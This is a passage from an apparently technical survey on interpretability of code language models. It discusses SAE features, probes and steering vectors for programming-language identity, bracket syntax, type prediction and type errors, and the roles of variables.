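These studies don't rule out a feature that detects Python well. Python files repeat the same evidence at many tokens, and a feature can be right most of the time using only some of it. Such a feature is much less likely to be the model's only representation of the language, since later layers may also have access to `def`, the colons and the indentation through the vectors of earlier tokens.

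A claim that the feature is specific to Python also depends on which languages are compared. Yin and colleagues' results for Llama make JavaScript an obvious negative example. Ruby belongs in the test because its syntax is similar, and TypeScript because Lucchetti and Guha found signs that models predict types in partly the same way in TypeScript and Python. If the feature is also active on code with the same structure in one of these languages, a broader name such as "scripting language" may fit better.

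The number of features in the search needs the same scrutiny as Kumar and colleagues' component budget. Researchers can report results for the best feature, the best five and the best 40, comparing each with random groups of the same size. If the best feature performs as well as the best 40, they have a good case for calling it the Python feature in that SAE. If performance keeps rising as the group grows, it is more accurate to call it one of the features that respond to Python.

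A parser can be a stricter test than a keyword list of whether a feature controls which language the model writes. Suppose researchers boost a "Ruby" feature after a request for a function that adds two numbers. The output should be a program that a Ruby parser accepts, a Python parser rejects, and that passes Ruby tests. Both parsers would accept `x = 1`, so that output would not show that the model had changed languages.

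## Features for syntax

A parser can give every token's exact place in a program, but not which features a model ought to have. Small artificial languages are a good place to start on that question because researchers know every rule of the grammar and can train a model on such a language alone.

### Brackets of two kinds

Dyck-2 is the language of correctly matched round and square brackets. It contains `([])` but not `([)]`. Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, define it with these rules:

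S → SS, or B₁, or B₂

B₁ → (S), or

B₂ → [S], or []

The grammar produces a string by starting with S and replacing capital letters until only brackets are left. For example, S becomes B₁, then (S), then (B₂), then ([]). *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2026) defines a probabilistic grammar as one that also gives each rule a probability, with the probabilities for each letter adding up to 1. If the four replacements have probabilities of 0.4, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, the derivation's probability is their product, 0.04.

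A parser reads the string from left to right and keeps a list of the brackets that are still open. Each closing bracket has to match the last one on the list. This is how the list develops for `([()])`, along with two features that a model might have:

| Token read | Still open | Depth | May come next | "Depth 2 or more" | "Last open bracket is square" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(` | `(` | 1 | `(` `[` `)` | off | off |
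| `[` | `([` | 2 | `(` `[` `]` | on | on |
| `(` | `([(` | 3 | `(` `[` `)` | on | off |
| `)` | `([` | 2 | `(` `[` `]` | on | on |
| `]` | `(` | 1 | `(` `[` `)` | off | off |
| `)` | none | 0 | `(` `[` or the end | off | off |

The fourth token is the most useful test of the "last open bracket" feature, because the token is a round bracket while the last open bracket is square. A feature that only recognised the character `[` would not activate on it.

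The last open bracket determines which closing bracket may come next. After it is closed, the bracket before it determines the next one, so the parser has to keep an ordered list of all the open brackets. With two kinds of bracket, there are 2ᵈ possible lists at depth d, or 2,048 at depth 11. The depth alone would be enough if there were only one kind.

### Features in three small grammars

Menon and colleagues trained a small transformer on each of three languages: Dyck-2, arithmetic expressions with the operator in front, and a fragment of English with six parts of speech and ten words for each. The models had two layers and used vectors of 128 numbers. Over 99% of the strings they generated were valid. The SAEs had 128 to 1,024 features and took the residual stream after the first layer as input.

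In the arithmetic language, a parser only has to count how many expressions are still missing. The count starts at 1, and a symbol that takes n expressions changes it by n − 1:

missing = 1 + Σ(nᵢ − 1)

In `add 3 neg 5`, which means 3 + (−5), the count of expressions still needed is 2 after `add`, which takes two. The number `3` takes none and lowers the count to 1, `neg` takes one and leaves it at 1, and `5` lowers it to 0, which completes the expression.

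The researchers inspected features by hand, guessed what each one responded to, and measured the correlation between the guess and the feature's activation. Most of the features they list are these:

| Language | What the feature responds to | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | exactly one expression missing | 0.972 |
| Arithmetic | the last token | 0.984 |
| English | adverbs | 0.999 |
| English | adjectives | 0.985 |
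| English | verbs | 0.964 |
| English | conjunctions | 0.932 |
| Dyck-2 | depth of 11 or more | 0.924 |

Another Dyck-2 feature's value at an opening bracket determines its value at the matching closing bracket, mostly at shallow depths. None of the listed features simply indicates that the last open bracket is square, although choosing the right closing bracket requires that information.

The English features are the least informative about syntax, despite their high correlations. If each word belongs to only one part of speech, looking up the current word identifies adjectives perfectly without any parsing. A better test would be whether features separate subjects from objects. In this grammar, a verb can follow a subject noun but not an object noun, so the model has to use context to tell them apart. The SAEs behind the English and Dyck-2 features in the table were also not very sparse,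 since they could have 128 features active at once, as many as the vector has dimensions.

### Training settings and causal effects

The results depended heavily on how the SAEs were trained. Menon and colleagues had the models generate strings while running on the SAE's reconstruction, and counted how many strings were still valid:

| SAE | Dyck-2 | Arithmetic | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty, no normalisation | 0.01% | 33.31% | 0.29% |
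| L1 penalty, inputs normalised | 0.01% | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| TopK, no normalisation | 49.27% | 99.88% | 92.46% |
| TopK, inputs normalised | 50.02% | 99.76% | 80.79% |
| TopK, inputs and reconstructions normalised | 0.06% | 0.0% | 0.37% |

Each figure is an average over several SAE sizes and sparsity levels, so a few bad settings can pull it down. Even so, someone who tried only the L1 penalty on Dyck-2 would probably have concluded that the model had no features for nesting. On the researchers' list, only the feature for the last token of an arithmetic expression came from an L1 SAE.

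They then tested whether the features affected the model's output by clamping one feature at every token while the model generated text. If the "one expression missing" feature controlled the count, clamping it to its maximum should make the model stop after one more expression. They tried four unfinished sequences that needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions. The model wrote exactly the number needed each time, whether they clamped the feature to its maximum, to zero or to minus its maximum. Clamping the adjective feature had essentially no effect on the mix of parts of speech or on how many sentences were grammatical.

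One possible explanation is that the second layer computes the count itself from the earlier tokens. The test was also fairly mild, since the clamp never exceeded the feature's highest normal activation, whereas Templeton and colleagues used values 5 or 10 times as high.

Menon and colleagues also tried to train SAEs whose features do have effects. Let f₁ and f₂ be the lists of feature activations at two tokens of the same string, and let g be the rest of the model, which turns such a list into scores for the next token. They added a term to the loss that penalises the difference between

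g(m f₁ + (1 − m) f₂) and m g(f₁) + (1 − m) g(f₂)

for random values of m between 0 and 1. A blend of two tokens' features should then produce the same blend of their outputs. With this term, clamping the adjective feature made nouns more common, as it should in a grammar where only a noun can follow an adjective. However, the share of grammatical sentences dropped sharply as soon as the mix of words shifted noticeably.

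The new term produced features only for adjectives, verbs and adverbs, which require no parsing because their possible successors are the same wherever they occur. It produced no interpretable features for Dyck-2 or arithmetic, where the next token depends on what is still open.

### The same grammar with other SAE designs

In *Projecting Assumptions* (March 2025), Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues reused the English grammar to compare four SAE designs. They argue that each design can only isolate concepts arranged in a certain way. A ReLU or JumpReLU feature is active on one side of a flat boundary in activation space, so it cannot pick out a cluster that lies between other clusters. A TopK SAE uses the same number of features at every token, although some parts of speech vary along more dimensions than others. Their own design, SpaDE, gives each feature a point in activation space and activates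 the feature when the model's vector is close to that point.

SpaDE's best features reached an F1 of 1 for the parts of speech. ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower, and their best sparsity level varied by part of speech. Looking up the current word would also give an F1 of 1, so the experiment is more informative about SAE designs than about syntax. When a search in a JumpReLU collection such as Gemma Scope finds no feature for some piece of syntax, these results suggest trying another SAE design before concluding that the model doesn't represent it.

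### Scoring features against a syntax tree

In a real language, each token belongs to several nodes of the syntax tree at once. Tree-sitter, a widely used parser, produces roughly this tree for `return len(items)`:

```
return_statement
  return
  call
    identifier: len
    argument_list
      (
      identifier: items
      )
```

The token `items` is an identifier inside an argument list, inside a call, inside a return statement. "Matches the syntax tree" can therefore mean several things:

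| Label | Tokens that carry it here | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| is an identifier | `len`, `items` | spelling often gives it away |
| is inside a call | `len`, `(`, `items`, `)` | long calls count for more than short ones |
| opens an argument list | `(` | the same character has other uses |
| closes an argument list | `)` | the model has to remember what the bracket opened |

For labels that cover long stretches, it helps to count nodes as well as tokens. Otherwise one function of 500 tokens affects the score as much as fifty functions of 10 tokens. The base rate matters too, since "inside a function definition" may be true of most tokens in a file.

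As with type errors, a label can attach to a token even when the model's input up to that point doesn't determine whether the label applies. A Python expression that starts with `(a` might become the tuple `(a, b)` or `(a)`, which is just `a` in brackets, so a label for tuples belongs at the closing bracket.

Few published code features have been checked this way. In a study of consistency, Song and colleagues compared SAEs trained from different seeds and listed one matched pair of features related to function bodies. GPT-4.1 described one feature as active on function definitions between the parameter list and the body, and the other as active on opening curly braces that begin function or method bodies. It rated the similarity of the two descriptions 9 out of 10.

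The descriptions imply different behavior in Python, which doesn't use curly braces for function bodies. If the first description is right, the feature should be active at the colon in `def f(a):`. If the second is right, the feature should be inactive there, and also at a brace that opens an `if` block in Java. Researchers could use a parser to check both cases, but the descriptions were based only on the ten passages where each feature was most active. Another feature in the study, described as active at the start of code blocks in Go and Rust, was matched with one for LaTeX mathematics, so finding a syntax feature in one SAE doesn't guarantee finding it in another.

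### Clusters instead of features

Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues (2025) used a parser in *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, but they tested clusters of token vectors instead of SAE features. They grouped the vectors from one layer into 350 clusters by similarity. Each token belongs to only one cluster, whereas an SAE can describe a token with many features at once.

A cluster C received a Tree-sitter tag if at least 85% of its tokens carried that tag. With H as the set of all tokens that carry it:

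|C ∩ H| / |C| ≥ 0.85

This is a precision score with no requirement for recall. A cluster of 20 string literals would pass even if thousands of others were elsewhere. The table shows the results for late layers, before and after the researchers fine-tuned (further trained) two of the models to predict the tree tag of each token:

| Model | Clusters with a tag, of 350 | Different tags found |
|---|---|---|
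| CodeBERT | 332 | 36 |
| CodeBERT, trained on tree tags | 342 | 55 |
| UniXcoder | 103 | 6 |
| UniXcoder, trained on tree tags | 344 | 49 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 285 | 21 |

The training used the same kind of tags as the test, which helps explain UniXcoder's rise from 103 to 344. The result shows that a model can learn to arrange its last layer by syntax when trained on these tags, not that it does so from reading code alone. Training UniXcoder to detect compilation errors, without tree tags, also raised the number, to 261. The original 103 may therefore reflect UniXcoder's last layer more than its grasp of syntax. In general, agreement with the syntax tree was highest in early and middle layers.

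The study also leaves out much of what people usually mean by syntax. The researchers removed tokens that occurred more than 15,000 times, such as `int`, `{` and `;`, because these produced huge, uninformative clusters. Many of the remaining tokens are probably names and numbers. In about a third of CodeBERT's original clusters, most tokens shared a prefix, so similar spelling may explain some of the matches.

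### Small circuits for quotes and brackets

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (OpenAI, 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues instead trained new, small transformers on Python, setting most of the weights to zero to make the models easier to understand. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

They wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its loss at a fixed target. The remaining parts, called circuits, were about 16 times smaller than the circuits in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

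The circuit that closes a string with the right kind of quote has 12 nodes (neurons and similar units) and 9 connections. It works in three steps:

1. In the first MLP, one neuron becomes active at any opening quote. Another becomes positive at a double quote and negative at a single one.
2. In layer 10, an attention head finds the token where the first neuron was active and copies the second neuron's value to the current token.
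3. The sign of that value determines which quote the model writes.

In this circuit, the type of quote is available only at the opening quote until layer 10. A search in an earlier layer might therefore not find an SAE feature that stays active throughout a double-quoted string, even though the model closes strings correctly.

The bracket circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages a signal for opening square brackets over all the text so far, and a later head checks whether the average is above a threshold. If k of the n tokens are opening brackets, the average is proportional to k/n, which is not the same as depth. With a threshold of 0.07, for example:

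| List | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Circuit's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, short | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | flat |
| Nested, short | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | nested |
| Nested, long | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | flat, which is wrong |

These numbers are made up, but Gao and colleagues found both errors that the mechanism predicts. The model wrote too few closing brackets after long nested lists, and too many after a flat list when an earlier comment contained unmatched opening brackets. Ordinary models of similar ability also made mistakes on long lists, so the shortcut may not be unique to sparse models.

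On short lists, a "nesting depth" feature based on this average would agree almost perfectly with a parser. A good test therefore has to vary list length while keeping depth fixed, and add brackets inside comments and strings. It should also compare activation strength with depth, because the circuit encodes depth in the size of a signal, and a score based only on whether the feature fires would miss that.

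The main advantage of these circuits over SAE features is that the connections are visible. However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, so the method can't be used directly on large models.

Gao and colleagues tried to get around this by training a sparse model together with an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. Each bridge resembles an SAE whose features are the sparse model's own activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for quote type and translated the change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quote after a double one. A similar change to a signal for "this line should end in a colon" had a weaker effect.

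The circuits are also favourable examples, since the researchers chose three tasks that looked simple and spent about a day on each. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied the same kind of model more broadly in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They set one weight at a time to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write short Python functions to identify those tokens. A function passed if it picked out no more than half of all tokens, restoring the weight only at those tokens recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it only at the other tokens recovered at most 25%.

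On new text, 15% of the sampled nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse code model reliably passed this test, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary model. Most of the sparse model's weights therefore still lack a simple description. The method may have missed some descriptions, because the language model was given only eight tokens on either side of each affected token and could not have recognised a link to a bracket much further back.

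### One language, many grammars

The bracket circuit tracks a quantity that does not appear in any Python grammar. Even a model that parsed perfectly might not use the variables of any particular grammar, because different grammars can describe the same language. Menon and colleagues acknowledge this and say they chose the descriptions they found most intuitive.

Their rule S → SS already allows two trees for `()()()`, one that groups the first two pairs and one that groups the last two. Let B stand for a single pair of brackets with its contents. Either of these rules could replace the original:

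S → BS, or B

S → SB, or B

Both grammars produce the same strings as before, but each string now has only one tree in each grammar. If the longer option has the same probability in both grammars, they also produce each string with the same probability, so a model could not learn from any amount of training text which grammar generated it. The trees still differ. In a row of ten pairs, the last pair is deepest in the tree under the first rule, and the first pair is deepest under the second. A feature for depth in the tree could therefore match one grammar and not the other, although the number of open brackets is the same in both.

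The same thing happens with real parsers. Python's grammar up to version 3.8 put `a + b + c` into a single node with three terms, while the grammar introduced in version 3.9 nests `a + b` inside a larger sum. Tree-sitter includes nodes for a function call's brackets, but Python's `ast` module leaves them out. A feature for the end of an argument list would match a node boundary in Tree-sitter's tree but have no counterpart in the `ast` tree.

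The set of valid strings determines some of what a model must distinguish, whichever grammar describes them. Two unfinished strings are equivalent if exactly the same continuations complete them. In Dyck-2, they are equivalent only when their lists of open brackets are identical, because the closing brackets that complete one list don't complete any other. A model that never makes a mistake must therefore respond differently to different lists. But it doesn't have to store the list at each token, because it can look back at earlier tokens, as the quote circuit does.

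Menon and colleagues go further for arithmetic. They take the "one expression missing" feature as strong evidence that the model counts, because the procedure they give for finding those tokens without a counter is convoluted. But a transformer could use a simpler method. By their formula, exactly one expression is missing when Σ(nᵢ − 1), and therefore the average of nᵢ − 1 over the text so far, is zero. An attention head that averages over the text, like the one in the bracket circuit, could detect this without knowing the count. Nobody has shown that their model works this way, but the feature is consistent with both explanations.

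However, Parley and colleagues cite work showing that transformers trained on probabilistic grammars approximately carry out the inside algorithm, a standard parsing method. The algorithm computes how likely each symbol of the grammar is to produce each stretch of text. A model that did this would have internal variables close to those of the grammar. But the algorithm adds up the probabilities of all possible trees, while a parser for code usually returns only one tree. In one of Parley and colleagues' grammars, the string `efdef` has two trees with different symbols at the top. A feature that tracked the probability of one of those symbols could be partly active on `efdef`, which would be a false alarm according to labels from the other tree.

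So a match with a node type, like a type checker's verdict, holds only for a specific tool and version, and the score is worth repeating with a second parser's tree. Bracket depth and the last open bracket don't need this check, because they are the same in every correct parser of the language. A feature that matches no node type in either tree may still track syntax in a form that neither grammar uses, such as the share of opening brackets in the text so far.

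## Features for types and type errors

A bracket is visible in the text, but a variable's type may not appear near where the program uses the variable. So "a feature for types" can mean several things, and one description may fit them all.

### Four properties that look alike

This Python program has one type error, in its last line:

```python
def repeat(word: str, times: int) -> str:
    return word * times

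count = 3
repeat("ab", count)
repeat("ab", "3")
```

| Property | Example | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|
| Written annotation | `int` on the first line | parser |
| Type of a variable in use | `count` in the first call holds an integer | type checker |
| Type expected next | after each `"ab",` the function needs an integer | type checker |
| Mismatch between two types | the second call supplies a string instead | type checker |

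A feature that is active at `count` in the first call might respond to the integer that the variable holds, or to the fact that `repeat` requires an integer there. Code that passes the type checker rarely separates the two, because the type a function gets must be compatible with the type it requires. The faulty call does, because `repeat` still requires an integer but gets a string. The feature might also respond to the name `count`, which programmers tend to use for numbers.

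A feature that is active at `"3"` in the last line may detect type errors, or it may only respond to digits in quotation marks, which also appear in correct code such as `print("3")`. The error becomes certain only at the closing bracket, because until then the line could continue as `"3".count("3")`, which is an integer.

Vasson and colleagues searched Gemma 3 4B for a feature that tracks flags, which are two-valued variables that change at most once. Neuronpedia labels one of the features they selected "boolean data types". It is active where a loop changes `ret` from `False` to `True`, but also on the assignment `down = False` and on an English sentence about a Boolean. These examples fit the Boolean type better than they fit a flag. However, responding only to the words `True` and `False` would explain the code examples equally well, so the label needs to be tested on Boolean expressions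 without those words, such as `x > 3`.

### What dictionary studies have found

Templeton and colleagues mention features in Claude 3 Sonnet that track type signatures. A function's signature lists the types of its arguments and result, so the signature of `repeat` is `(str, int) -> str`. The features appear in two lists of examples, next to features for famous people and countries, and the paper gives no score for them.

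A signature feature could track the types themselves or just the written annotations, in which case it is a syntax feature. The team found that features for basic elements of Python code partly carried over to Java but not to more distant languages such as Haskell. Haskell puts the signature on its own line, as in `repeat :: String -> Int -> String`. If a signature feature is inactive there, it probably tracks Python's notation. It should also be tested on Python functions without annotations, whose types a checker can sometimes infer.

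The code error feature from the same study is active when a program passes a string instead of an integer, but also when a program divides by zero, so the feature isn't specific to type errors.

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have scored SAE features against a type checker. The nearest SAE studies use broader labels. Tahimic and Cheng compared correct and incorrect programs, and *Risk Assessment Framework for Code LLMs via Leveraging Internal States* (2025) compared buggy and correct lines. A feature that scores well on these labels may be unrelated to types.

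### What probes can read

Probes give better evidence. In *TypeProbe*, Gorgone and Carcassi (2026) generated 90,000 programs in each of Java, annotated Python and unannotated Python. Each program defines two functions that take different types, then calls one with part of its name missing. The models, SantaCoder 1.1B and CodeLlama 7B, can fill in the missing part using the code before and after it.

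A linear probe at the point where the model would fill the gap predicts the type of the argument, the type of the result, or which function fits. The eight types are strings, Booleans, integers, floating-point numbers and lists of each. Names and values are random, so the probe can't learn that `n` is usually an integer.

The score, called selectivity, is the probe's accuracy minus that of a similar probe trained on random labels. Its maximum is about 87.5 for the two type questions and 50 for the choice of function. In this table for SantaCoder, the first number is for ordinary programs, and the second is for programs whose names suggest a wrong type, such as `var_int` for a string:

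| The probe predicts | Java | Python with annotations | Python without annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| the argument's type | 87 / 71 | 86 / 70 | 85 / 76 |
| the result's type | 83 / 72 | 79 / 68 | 40 / 32 |
| which function fits | 47 / 37 | 43 / 25 | 4 / 1 |

The argument's type is easy to read even without annotations, and misleading names make it only somewhat harder. The result's type is much harder to read without annotations. In Java, the declaration `int y =` states the result's type just before the gap, so the high Java score may come from reading that annotation.

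Of the three tasks, choosing the function is the closest to detecting a type mismatch, because it requires comparing the argument with what each function accepts. Without annotations, the probe did little better than guessing on SantaCoder, and CodeLlama reached only 12 out of 50. Both models are small by current standards, and a larger one might do better.

Without annotations, the probes were also often better at telling lists from single values than at identifying what a list contained. An SAE feature described as "list of integers" might therefore respond to lists in general. Gorgone and Carcassi suggest SAEs as a next step.

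### Edits that make a model mispredict a type

Probes don't show whether a model uses the information they detect. In November 2025, Lucchetti and Guha tested whether models use type information by changing activations while the models predicted missing type annotations.

They started from code that passes a type checker, taken from 5,382 Python projects and 1.1 million TypeScript files. They hid one annotation, asked the model to fill it in, and kept the cases it got right. They then applied edits at random, one after another, until the model got the same annotation wrong:

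| Edit | Example |
|---|---|
| Rename an argument | `x: float` becomes `tmp: float` |
| Delete another annotation | `p: Point` becomes `p` |
| Rename a type defined in the program | `Point` becomes `Type0` |
| Rename a built-in type | the program defines a new name for it |

A parser-based tool made each change consistently throughout the program, so the types stayed the same. In one Python example, the model correctly predicted `dict` for an argument called `config`. After the tool renamed the argument to `__tmp0`, the model predicted `Repository`, a type it had made up.

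Each original program and its edited version form a pair. Let aᵢ⁺ be the activation vector for the i-th original at the last token before the missing annotation, and aᵢ⁻ the vector for the edited version. The steering vector for a layer is the average difference over N pairs:

v = (1/N) × Σ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻)

They used hundreds of pairs for each kind of edit and added the vectors to five consecutive layers, which worked better than using one or three. Each test set had 100 new failures, so accuracy without steering was zero. No type appeared more than four times in each set.

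Steering worked best in the later middle layers. It corrected 50% to 60% of the TypeScript failures that came from all the edits combined, depending on the model, and up to 80% of those that came only from renamed types. Results for Python were similar. The five models came from four families and had 1 to 7 billion parameters.

Steering vectors computed from TypeScript worked nearly as well on Python as vectors computed from Python, and vice versa. Random vectors did much worse, so the gain did not come just from disturbing the model. Putting two worked examples in the prompt almost always helped less than steering.

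Lucchetti and Guha conclude that the models have a robust mechanism for predicting types, which the two languages share and the edits fail to activate. The evidence that the models had not lost the answer is strong, but the vector may contain more than type information. Most of the original files were in the models' training data and the edited versions almost certainly were not, so the average difference could include a general signal that the code is familiar. This could be checked by computing a second vector from edited programs that the model still got right. If that vector corrected as many failures, familiarity would be the better explanation.

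The test also can't show how many correct predictions steering would spoil, because every test case began as a failure.

Steering did not make types more precise. Across 70 combinations of model, language and edit, it did worse where more of the wrong predictions already passed the type checker (correlation −0.69). Most of the wrong predictions that passed were vaguer than the original annotation, such as `any`, or `dict` instead of `Config`.

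### What an SAE version would need

These steering vectors are average differences, not SAE features. Each one combines everything that distinguishes the original programs from the edited ones across many types, so it can't be a direction for a single type such as "integer" or "string".

An SAE could split the vector into parts. Every activation is the SAE's reconstruction plus an error e, the part that the SAE misses. With D as the decoder matrix and bars for averages over the pairs, this gives:

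v = D(f̄⁺ − f̄⁻) + (ē⁺ − ē⁻)

The first term is the difference in each feature's average activation between the original and edited programs. Researchers could steer separately with each feature that makes a large contribution, and with the error term. If steering with the error term corrected most of the failures, the SAE's features would not have captured what matters for type prediction.

Boosting a feature for a particular type should also shift the prediction toward that type. For example, boosting an "integer" feature should make `int` more likely than `str`, even if the correct answer is `str`. A feature that restores whichever type is correct would not be specific to one type, and might instead be a feature for familiar code.

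The main public SAE collections do not cover the five models in the study, so researchers would have to train new SAEs or repeat the experiment on a model they do cover, such as Llama 3.1 8B. The SAE's training text should include prompts with a gap to fill, because the vector just before the gap carries information about the code on both sides.

### Why `any` passes the checker

TypeScript's `any` and Python's `Any` mark a value whose type the checker should not question. Phipps-Costin, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Solver-based Gradual Type Migration*, describe the rule behind this for a small language with optional types. Two types are consistent if they match everywhere except where one of them is unknown. The unknown type is therefore consistent with both `int` and `str`, although these are not consistent with each other. A checker that compares only neighbouring types accepts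 this program:

```python
x: Any = 5
y: str = x
```

One example is a function that adds 10 to its argument and then calls the argument as if it were a function. If the argument is annotated with the unknown type, the function passes the type checker, but any call to it must fail.

Precise annotations can also rule out calls that used to work. Another function uses its argument `f` only if a second argument is positive. Declaring `f` to be a function on integers describes its use exactly, but rules out passing 0 for both arguments.

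There may be several best answers. *Theory and Applications for Gradual Type Migration* (Mahmoud, 2023) discusses a program that passes `true` through two functions that return their arguments unchanged, then adds 1 to the result. A programmer can declare that the first function takes a Boolean or that the second takes an integer, but the checker rejects the program with both declarations.

An annotation that passes the type checker may be vague, too strict for callers elsewhere, or one of several good choices. Lucchetti and Guha counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the original annotation, which excludes vague answers such as `any` but also some that are as good as the programmer's.

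### Is type prediction undecidable?

Lucchetti and Guha call gradual type prediction undecidable and cite Migeed and Palsberg (2020), in *What is Decidable about Gradual Types?*. That paper does not prove this. For a small language with optional types, it gives algorithms that decide three questions about a program:

- whether any annotation can become more precise
- whether one version is more precise than all the others
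- whether the number of possible versions is finite

The fourth question is whether there is a version that can't be made more precise. Migeed and Palsberg prove that this is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm for it is known. Mahmoud, whose thesis contains this work, lists whether it is decidable as an open problem.

Whether predicting a type annotation is undecidable depends on what counts as a correct answer. If the annotation only has to pass the checker, `any` is always correct and the problem is trivial. If it has to be the narrowest type that covers every value the variable takes when the program runs, prediction is undecidable, by the earlier argument about programs that may never finish. For example, if `x = 0` comes before a program P that doesn't use `x`, and `x = "done"` comes after it, the narrowest type for `x` includes strings if and only if P finishes.

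Even checking a given annotation is undecidable in Python. *Python Type Hints are Turing Complete* (Roth, 2022) shows this using classes that inherit from types containing larger versions of themselves. To decide whether one type is acceptable in place of another, the checker may have to compare larger and larger types without end. Roth encodes the tape of a Turing machine in a type and the machine's rules in class definitions, so that the program passes the checker if and only if the machine accepts its input. A program with two small classes crashed mypy.

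Such programs are rare, and type checkers give an answer on most ordinary code. `Any` is the bigger practical problem for labelling a feature's activations. Tokens whose inferred type is `Any` should form a separate group, because `Any` gives no information about what they hold.

### A test for a type-error feature

Minimal pairs are the natural way to test for a mismatch. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) builds pairs for code correctness by planting a single fault in a working program. A planted fault usually changes a token, however, and a feature may respond to the new token. The following design avoids this by rearranging the same tokens:

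```python
def f(x: int) -> int: return x + 1
def g(x: str) -> str: return x + "!"
a = 5
b = "k"
f(a)
```

Swapping everything after the function names exchanges what `f` and `g` do. Swapping the two values exchanges what `a` and `b` hold. This gives four programs:

| | `f` takes an integer | `f` takes a string |
|---|---|---|
| `a = 5`, `b = "k"` | no error | type error |
| `a = "k"`, `b = 5` | type error | no error |

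All four programs contain the same Python tokens the same number of times, and all end in `f(a)`, so a classifier that uses only token counts or the last line can't identify which programs have an error. The two faulty programs also fail when run, so the type checker's results match the runtime results.

As in the `repeat` example, the error becomes certain only at the closing bracket (assuming that no later comment switches the checker off), so that is where to score a mismatch feature. The same programs also separate the other three properties:

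| Feature for | Read at | Should be active in |
|---|---|---|
| the annotation `int` | `int` in a definition | all four programs |
| an integer in use | `a` in the last line | the top row |
| an integer expected next | `(` in the last line | the left column |
| a type mismatch | `)` in the last line | the two programs with errors |

The score for each set of four programs is the feature's total activation at `)` in the two faulty programs minus its total in the two correct ones. An "integer in use" feature with an activation of 4.0 in both programs in the top row scores 4.0 − 4.0 = 0. A mismatch feature with an activation of 3.0 in both faulty programs scores 6.0. If it is active in only one of them, it scores 3.0 and may detect one kind of mismatch, such as a string passed as an integer. All four activations are therefore worth reporting along with the score.

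In these programs, `a` has the right type for `f` exactly when `b` has the right type for `g`, so a feature could pass the test by comparing `b` with `g` instead of `a` with `f`. Ending the programs in `f(b)` instead reverses every label without changing the definitions. A feature that detects type mismatches in the call should then fire on the programs where it didn't before, and stop firing on the others.

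Another version replaces `int` and `str` in the definitions with `Any`. The checker then accepts all four programs, but the same two still fail when run. If the feature stops activating, it probably depends on the written types. If it stays active, it is closer to a predictor of run-time failure, and labels from the checker would wrongly count its activations as false alarms.

The names should also vary at random from one set of four to the next, but stay the same within each set. Some sets should use names that suggest the wrong type, since the probes did worse on those. The final test should include types that did not appear in the search, such as lists, dictionaries and classes defined in the program, to check that the feature does more than distinguish digits from quotation marks.

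Each program used to check a feature should contain all the evidence about its types. In real projects, some of that evidence is in other files, so a feature may miss an error in one file because the model was not given the evidence needed to detect it. SALT, the annotation system in *Prompt Less, Infer More* (2026), uses static analysis to gather this evidence from the whole project before querying a language model.

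A probe trained on the same closing brackets should be given the same test. It will probably do well on code with type annotations and much worse on code without them, based on the evidence from SantaCoder and CodeLlama.

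## Features for what a variable does

Two variables can both hold integers but do different jobs. One might count the rounds of a loop while the other adds up prices. Their values change differently as the program runs, which neither a grammar nor a type checker records. In October 2026, Vasson and colleagues compared SAE features and probes in five models with labels from their static-analysis rules, to test whether language models represent this difference.

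### Eleven roles

The labels come from research on how people understand programs. Sajaniemi, in *An Introduction to the Roles of Variables*, observes that variables follow a few standard patterns and calls these patterns roles. A variable's role depends on the sequence of values it takes and on how each new value relates to other variables. It does not depend on what the program uses the value for. This function contains seven of the eleven roles:

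```python
def review(prices):
    total = 0
    highest = prices[0]
    previous = prices[0]
    fell = False
    for i in range(len(prices)):
        price = prices[i]
        total = total + price
        if price > highest:
            highest = price
        if price < previous:
            fell = True
        previous = price
    return total, highest, fell
```

| Variable | Role | How its value changes |
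|---|---|---|
| `prices` | fixed value | stays the same throughout |
| `i` | stepper | goes through a predictable sequence |
| `price` | most-recent holder | takes each new item in turn |
| `total` | gatherer | combines all the items so far |
| `highest` | most-wanted holder | keeps the best item so far |
| `previous` | follower | takes the old value of another variable |
| `fell` | one-way flag | has two possible values and changes at most once |

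The other four roles are the walker, which moves through a data structure such as a linked list; the temporary, which holds a value only briefly; the container, a collection that gains or loses elements; and the organizer, a collection that the program only reorders.

A variable's role depends on more than syntax. `total = total + price` and `total = total + 1` have nearly the same syntax tree, but the second would make `total` a stepper. So would the first if `price` never changed. The role of `total` therefore depends partly on the line that gives `price` a new value in each round.

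Roles are also less exact than brackets or types. Sajaniemi and Navarro Prieto (2005), in *Roles of Variables in Experts’ Programming Knowledge*, describe them as cognitive rather than technical concepts. Their example is a variable that takes the values of the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8), where each number is the sum of the previous two. A mathematician who knows the sequence may see the variable as a stepper, while a novice may see it as a gatherer. Sajaniemi and Navarro Prieto also cite an earlier study in which computer science teachers, after a short tutorial, assigned the right role 85% of the time.

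In one study, professional programmers who had never heard of variable roles grouped 30 variables by similarity. On a scale where 1 means identical groupings, their groups scored an average of 0.51 for agreement with the roles and 0.19 for agreement with groups based on the form of the assignment. The programmers disagreed about some cases, such as whether repeatedly dividing by a constant is a kind of counting. Roles therefore seem to describe something programmers notice, but any automatic rule for assigning them must settle on one answer in the disputed cases.

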